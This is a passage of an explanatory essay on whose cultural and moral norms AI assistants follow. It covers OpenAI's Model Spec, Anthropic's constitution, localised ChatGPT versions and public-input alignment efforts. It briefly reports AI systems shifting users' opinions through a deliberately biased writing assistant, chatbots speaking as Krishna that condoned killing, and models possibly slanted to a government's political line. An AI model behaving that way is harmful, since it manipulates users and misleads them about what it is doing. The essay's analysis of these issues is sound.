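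When people wrote with the assistant's suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike, mainly because the Indian ones changed. The assistant tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Indians often rejected these ideas, but their style still moved towards the American one, with fewer details that an Indian reader would recognise. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, but had to correct more of them, so their writing sped up less.

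The experiment included people who wrote without the tool, so it is good evidence that the suggestions caused the change, but that evidence is narrower than critics sometimes imply. Everyone wrote in English, and the tool guessed the next few words from very little context, whereas someone using ChatGPT can ask for a paragraph about Diwali. The experiment also could not show whether people kept writing differently after they stopped using the tool.

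A change in how someone describes a festival also doesn't show that their beliefs have changed, but Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that a writing assistant can shift people's opinions. They asked about 1,500 Americans to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. Those people leaned towards the assistant's side both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The researchers had biased the assistant on purpose, however, and nobody appears to have tested whether months of ordinary use change what Indians or Nigerians think about marriage, religion or their parents.

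## Whose norms a model should follow

Survey comparisons can show that a model discusses marriage more like an American than like an Egyptian, but people disagree about how developers should respond. Some want the same rules everywhere, some want assistants to adapt to each country's laws and customs, and some want users and their communities to choose.

Suppose a 23-year-old woman in Jaipur asks a free assistant, in Hindi, whether to refuse a marriage her parents have arranged. She has nothing against the man, but she wants to finish her master's degree first, and her father has already told the relatives.

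### The same rules everywhere

One argument for common rules is that they protect the people whom local norms treat worst. If an assistant recognised a woman's right to refuse a husband only where that right was already popular, it would fail the women who most needed it, those whose families would deny it. Common rules are also fairly easy to check, because anyone can ask the same question from Jaipur and Chicago and compare the answers. A company can also cite them when a minister wants special treatment.

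The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an obvious source for such rules. Article 16 requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses to a marriage. A model that followed it would first look for signs of force, such as threats or a confiscated phone. If it found any, it would tell the woman that nobody may force her to marry, and give her the number of India's women's helpline, 181.

Critics argue that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights presents Western values as universal. The American Anthropological Association raised roughly this objection in 1947, during the drafting, and most of Africa was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the declaration a year later. But the drafters were not all Westerners. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, persuaded them to replace "all men" with "all human beings". The objection is therefore fairly weak when applied to a short list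 of basic rights.

The objection is much stronger against a developer's other decisions. As far as the model can tell, nobody is forcing the woman in Jaipur, and no declaration settles whether a degree is worth a quarrel with her father. The developer must still choose how the model discusses her problem, and will probably draw on its own staff's idea of a sensible conversation. Many complaints about universal rules are really about defaults like this one, which the developer applies everywhere.

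### Adaptation to each country

An assistant should arguably learn how its users live, as a good doctor does after moving abroad. "Tell your parents no and stay with a friend" may be reasonable advice in Chicago but terrible advice for someone who would lose her home and the money for her fees. A political argument for adapting is that a foreign company has little standing to overrule a question that a democracy has settled, since OpenAI's staff, for example, don't answer to Indian voters as India's Parliament does.

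In the Jaipur case, however, local law and custom differ. A court can annul a Hindu marriage if someone obtained consent by force, and India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that two adults who want to marry do not need the consent of their family or community. Custom gives parents much more say. In a national survey from 2011–12, only about 5% of married women said they alone had chosen their husband. A model that followed the law would tell the woman she is free to refuse, while one that followed custom would give her parents' choice a lot of weight and perhaps suggest a long engagement.

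It is also unclear whose customs should count, since a Dalit family, a Muslim family and a family of Jaipur professionals may have different expectations. A national average hides these differences and includes the views of the men and parents whose wishes she is weighing against her own.

In other countries the law is the problem. Uganda's Parliament passed a law in 2023 that punishes gay sex with up to life in prison and promoting homosexuality with up to 20 years. The law was popular, so an assistant that followed the democratic argument would side with the majority against the people the law threatens. Where a government does not answer to voters, "local norms" may mean only what the government wants.

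Supporters of adaptation can reply that a model should adapt the information it gives to local circumstances, but not its moral judgments. It would tell the woman what Indian law says, how families often react to a refusal and how other couples have negotiated a delay, but would not tell her that her parents are right because most Indians think so. This seems correct, and people who favour common rules could accept it. They could still disagree with supporters of adaptation about what to put first, because opening with the helpline number steers her differently from opening with ways to persuade her father.

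### Choice by the user or community

The woman knows far more about her father than a developer or a parliament does. She may be devout and want to honour her parents' wishes, or she may have already decided to refuse and want help saying no. If users choose the norms, the developer doesn't have to decide what daughters owe their parents for all its users. The model asks the woman what matters to her and helps on those terms. It might draft a message to her father that accepts the match and asks for a wedding after her final exams.

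Most people never tell an app their values, just as few opt out of having their chats used for training, so the developer's defaults will govern most conversations. Family members share phones in many Indian homes, so instructions saved by a brother could shape the answers his sister gets. An assistant that adopts each user's outlook may also tell people what they already believe, which is little help to someone who is unsure.

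A religious or language group could write instructions for its members instead. This would suit communities that are too small for a government or a foreign company to care about. But the group's leaders may be the people a woman using the assistant needs to resist. Caste councils in northern India, for example, have punished some couples for marrying against the rules. In 2023, several Indian chatbots answered questions in the voice of the god Krishna, and Rest of World found that some of them condoned killing as a religious duty. Community assistants are much less worrying if members can easily switch to another one, but then the individual, rather than the community, really chooses which norms the assistant follows.

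The approaches diverge more sharply for a gay man in Kampala who asks whether there is something wrong with him:

| The model follows | What it tells him |
|---|---|
| Common rules based on human rights | No, there is nothing wrong with him. It also warns him about Ugandan law and explains how to stay safe |
| Ugandan law | Possibly nothing, because a sympathetic answer could count as promotion |
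| Majority opinion in Uganda | That most people around him consider homosexuality wrong |
| His own stated values | It depends on what he says. If he wants a Christian view, it can include churches that would accept him as well as those that would not |

Choice is the most attractive of these for advice about his own life, but it doesn't protect him if the government decides which assistants he can use. Only a rule that neither users nor governments can change would guarantee that the model never helps anyone persecute him.

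### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI combines all three approaches. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version of ChatGPT to use local languages and accents, follow local law and reflect cultural norms. But localisation may affect only language or tone, and "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also says it will not let its models assist persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation in any country.

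If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything it has added. The man in Kampala would at least learn that he should look elsewhere, which is better than a bland answer that hides the omission, but he might still not find out where he can safely get HIV medicine. OpenAI also promises users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" but does not explain which promise takes priority when a law forbids that information.

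OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override the highest rules. Users can change others, such as the default of objectivity, by asking explicitly, and hints in the conversation can override the lowest rules, called guidelines. OpenAI promised that localisation would never override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a law can change the substance of an answer.

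The rule that no topic is off limits was only a guideline in that version, so the promise did not cover it. But another rule forbade the model to steer users by refusing to discuss controversial subjects. If a government asked OpenAI, without passing a law, to keep ChatGPT away from a sensitive subject, the company could use its own text to justify either agreeing or refusing.

The limits on localisation also apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, other companies that build on its models and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their members to follow the same principles. A mobile operator that built its own assistant on an OpenAI model could have it argue from one political viewpoint, and customers might never know. OpenAI responds that people can always use ChatGPT itself, but this helps only those who can get it and have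 some reason to suspect the operator's assistant.

#### Moral questions in the Model Spec

In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to answer moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception was violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should clearly call wrong. OpenAI's examples were genocide and slavery, which almost all users will agree are wrong. Forced marriage presumably qualifies too, but it is less clear whether laws against gay sex do. The United Nations Human Rights Committee found in 1994 that such a law violated the right to privacy, but dozens of countries still have one.

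One of OpenAI's examples resembles the question from Jaipur. A user asks whether to break up with a man she is no longer sure she likes. The approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when her feelings changed, while the rejected one tells her to leave him. The approved answer doesn't recommend an outcome, but it assumes that the decision is hers alone, which many parents in Jaipur would dispute. That assumption is a moral position, even if it is easy to defend because she is the one who would be married.

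OpenAI shows more sensitivity to custom in an example about the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer that says modern courts should probably replace the *jirga*, though an Afghan woman who has lost a case before one might prefer that answer.

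OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged, so the exception for legal compliance remains.

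According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following "relevant social and professional norms". For the woman in Jaipur, those could be her parents' norms or her classmates', and the model has to determine which are relevant. Objectivity remains the default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume she wants one, even if she mentions that she is Indian. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers barely changed when users said where they were from. This may frustrate people who want local answers, but it is roughly what OpenAI's rules require on moral questions.

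The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise something the woman could regret, such as a lasting break with her father or an unfinished degree, but must not treat its prediction as her decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it trains models to follow a published order of authority partly because the alternative would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It still does some of this, since it decides which rights are fundamental and which rules users may change. Publishing the rules at least lets people in other countries argue with those decisions. The rules are also an aim, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*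 that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow them.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. It wrote its January 2026 constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude produce training examples from it and rank possible answers.

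*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists the constitution's few absolute prohibitions, which cover dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, child sexual abuse material and illegitimate seizures of power. None of them would decide the case in Jaipur or Kampala. Where the prohibitions don't apply, Anthropic wants Claude to behave in a way that people "across ethical traditions" would find sensible and "culturally savvy", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions.

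This gives Claude more freedom than ChatGPT to adapt its answer to the person, but also makes a wrong answer harder to identify. Anthropic could call it respect for the woman's autonomy if Claude encouraged her to refuse, or respect for her way of life if Claude encouraged her to talk to her parents first. Anthropic also wants Claude to seem fair to people "across the political spectrum", but the spectrum in Washington differs from the one in Delhi or Cairo.

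Anthropic does not appear to have published a policy on national versions of Claude or on what it would do if a government demanded changes. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even when a company that has built a product on the model instructs it not to. This protection is useful and goes further than OpenAI's. But Claude need not explain why it can't help, so a user might not find out that a law was the reason.

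Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app are much shorter. In them, Google promises a range of views on contested political and moral questions unless the user asks for one side, but says little about how to handle national law or custom. Meta seems to have published no full account of how its assistant should behave. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such subjects, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. "Left" and "both sides" fit a two-party argument in the United States better than a question about caste or the authority of parents. Because Meta's assistant is built into WhatsApp, the lack of published rules matters particularly to people in India and Africa.

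### Versions for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's first announced local version of ChatGPT is for students in Estonia. The company is testing it there, and it takes account of the national curriculum and local teaching methods. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 and planned to reach about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils in its first year.

Teaching the local syllabus is probably the least controversial kind of localisation, since a tutor that teaches a different one from the school is not much use. But a curriculum contains judgements. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined voluntarily, and Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority has grown up hearing both accounts. The evidence strongly supports the Estonian account, so ChatGPT can follow the syllabus and still teach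 the history accurately, which it could not do in a country whose textbooks leave out a massacre.

The ChatGPT version reported for the United Arab Emirates is a harder test. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported in February that OpenAI was working on this version with G42, a technology company chaired by the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the country's government would use it. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the model would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but the companies were still working out the details.

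OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public in the UAE, with notices where local law restricts an answer. A government version would probably fall outside its promises about consumer products, so civil servants might get a slanted answer with no notice. OpenAI has also promised never to use system prompts to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That promise does not cover further training, which, according to Albergotti, the company uses to adapt its models for local markets.

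OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion when the report appeared. The report contains no evidence that investors asked for political changes. Albergotti doubts that governments can control models as tightly as they controlled social media, because people can get around a model's restrictions or run an open model on their own device. Those options are more useful to a programmer in Dubai than to someone whose only assistant is a free app on a cheap phone.

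### India's dispute over Gemini

Governments can also influence a model without commissioning their own version. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism, the treatment of dissent and violence against religious minorities. It gave much more cautious answers when the user asked similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

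Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said on social media that the answer broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law.

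On 1 March the ministry advised platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indians. Two weeks later, after protests from start-ups and investors, it dropped the permission requirement but still wanted such models to carry warnings that they might be wrong. A few days before the ministry backed down, Google confirmed that Gemini would not answer many election questions in India, which was about to hold a general election. Google had announced a worldwide plan to limit election answers in December 2023, before the dispute, so the minister's complaint did not cause the restriction.

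The complaint was partly fair. A model that discusses accusations against one leader and avoids them for another is not even-handed, and common rules would require it to treat all three alike. But Google could meet that standard by answering the question about every leader or about none. Answering about none is safer for the company but leaves voters with less information.

The episode also shows a gap in the kind of notice OpenAI has since promised. Such notice has to cover omissions required by law, but it is much less clear that it would cover one made because a minister was angry and a new licensing rule seemed possible. This kind of pressure is common in rich countries too. In July 2025, Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's idea of ideological neutrality. Since American developers sell much the same models everywhere, the US government's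 preferences could affect answers in Jaipur more than the Indian government's do.

### Asking the public

Developers could reduce the dispute over who writes the rules by asking more people what the rules should be. OpenAI's early attempts were small. Before releasing a new version of its rulebook in February 2025, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but it admitted that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

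In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger exercise called collective alignment. It asked just over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of value-laden requests and explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the rules in the Model Spec, and looked for differences between the two sets of rankings, which mostly matched. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected a few. Participants were fairly open to political messages tailored to particular groups, for example, but the company refused to relax its limits on them because of the risk of mass persuasion.

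The participants answered in English, which leaves out most people in India and nearly all the poorest users anywhere. About fifty people per country are also too few to establish what its population thinks, let alone a minority within it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) confirm that public input led to several clarifications in the September 2025 rulebook, including on how the model treats confidential instructions. Those changes concern wording more than marriage or religion, and OpenAI did not report how much they changed any model's answers.

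The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, reaches more countries. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from 60 or more countries answer questions in their own language and vote on each other's statements. The questions cover their hopes and fears about AI, whether they would accept an AI companion, and which institutions they trust. In one round, participants trusted their chatbot more than their elected representatives, which gives some support to people who would rather governments did not decide what assistants say. The organisers share the results with developers and use them to design tests, but no developer appears to have named a model change that resulted from them.

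Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much bigger. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 models. The researchers then collected almost 200,000 comparisons between possible answers, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and released them for anyone to use in training.

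Meta's team also found a flaw in the usual way of collecting human feedback. A developer normally has a model write several answers to the same question and asks people to pick the best. If the model writes them independently, all of them may advise the woman in Jaipur to follow her heart. An Indian rater who wanted an answer that gave more weight to the woman's parents can then only choose the least objectionable one, and the developer learns nothing about what that rater wanted. The team instead had the model write a set of deliberately different answers, and models trained on the resulting choices learned people's differing preferences much better. The sample includes no low-income country, and Meta has not shown that this work changed the assistant in WhatsApp.

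In the clearest case of public input changing a model, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for an assistant. Their rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each set. The two did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in a low- or middle-income country.
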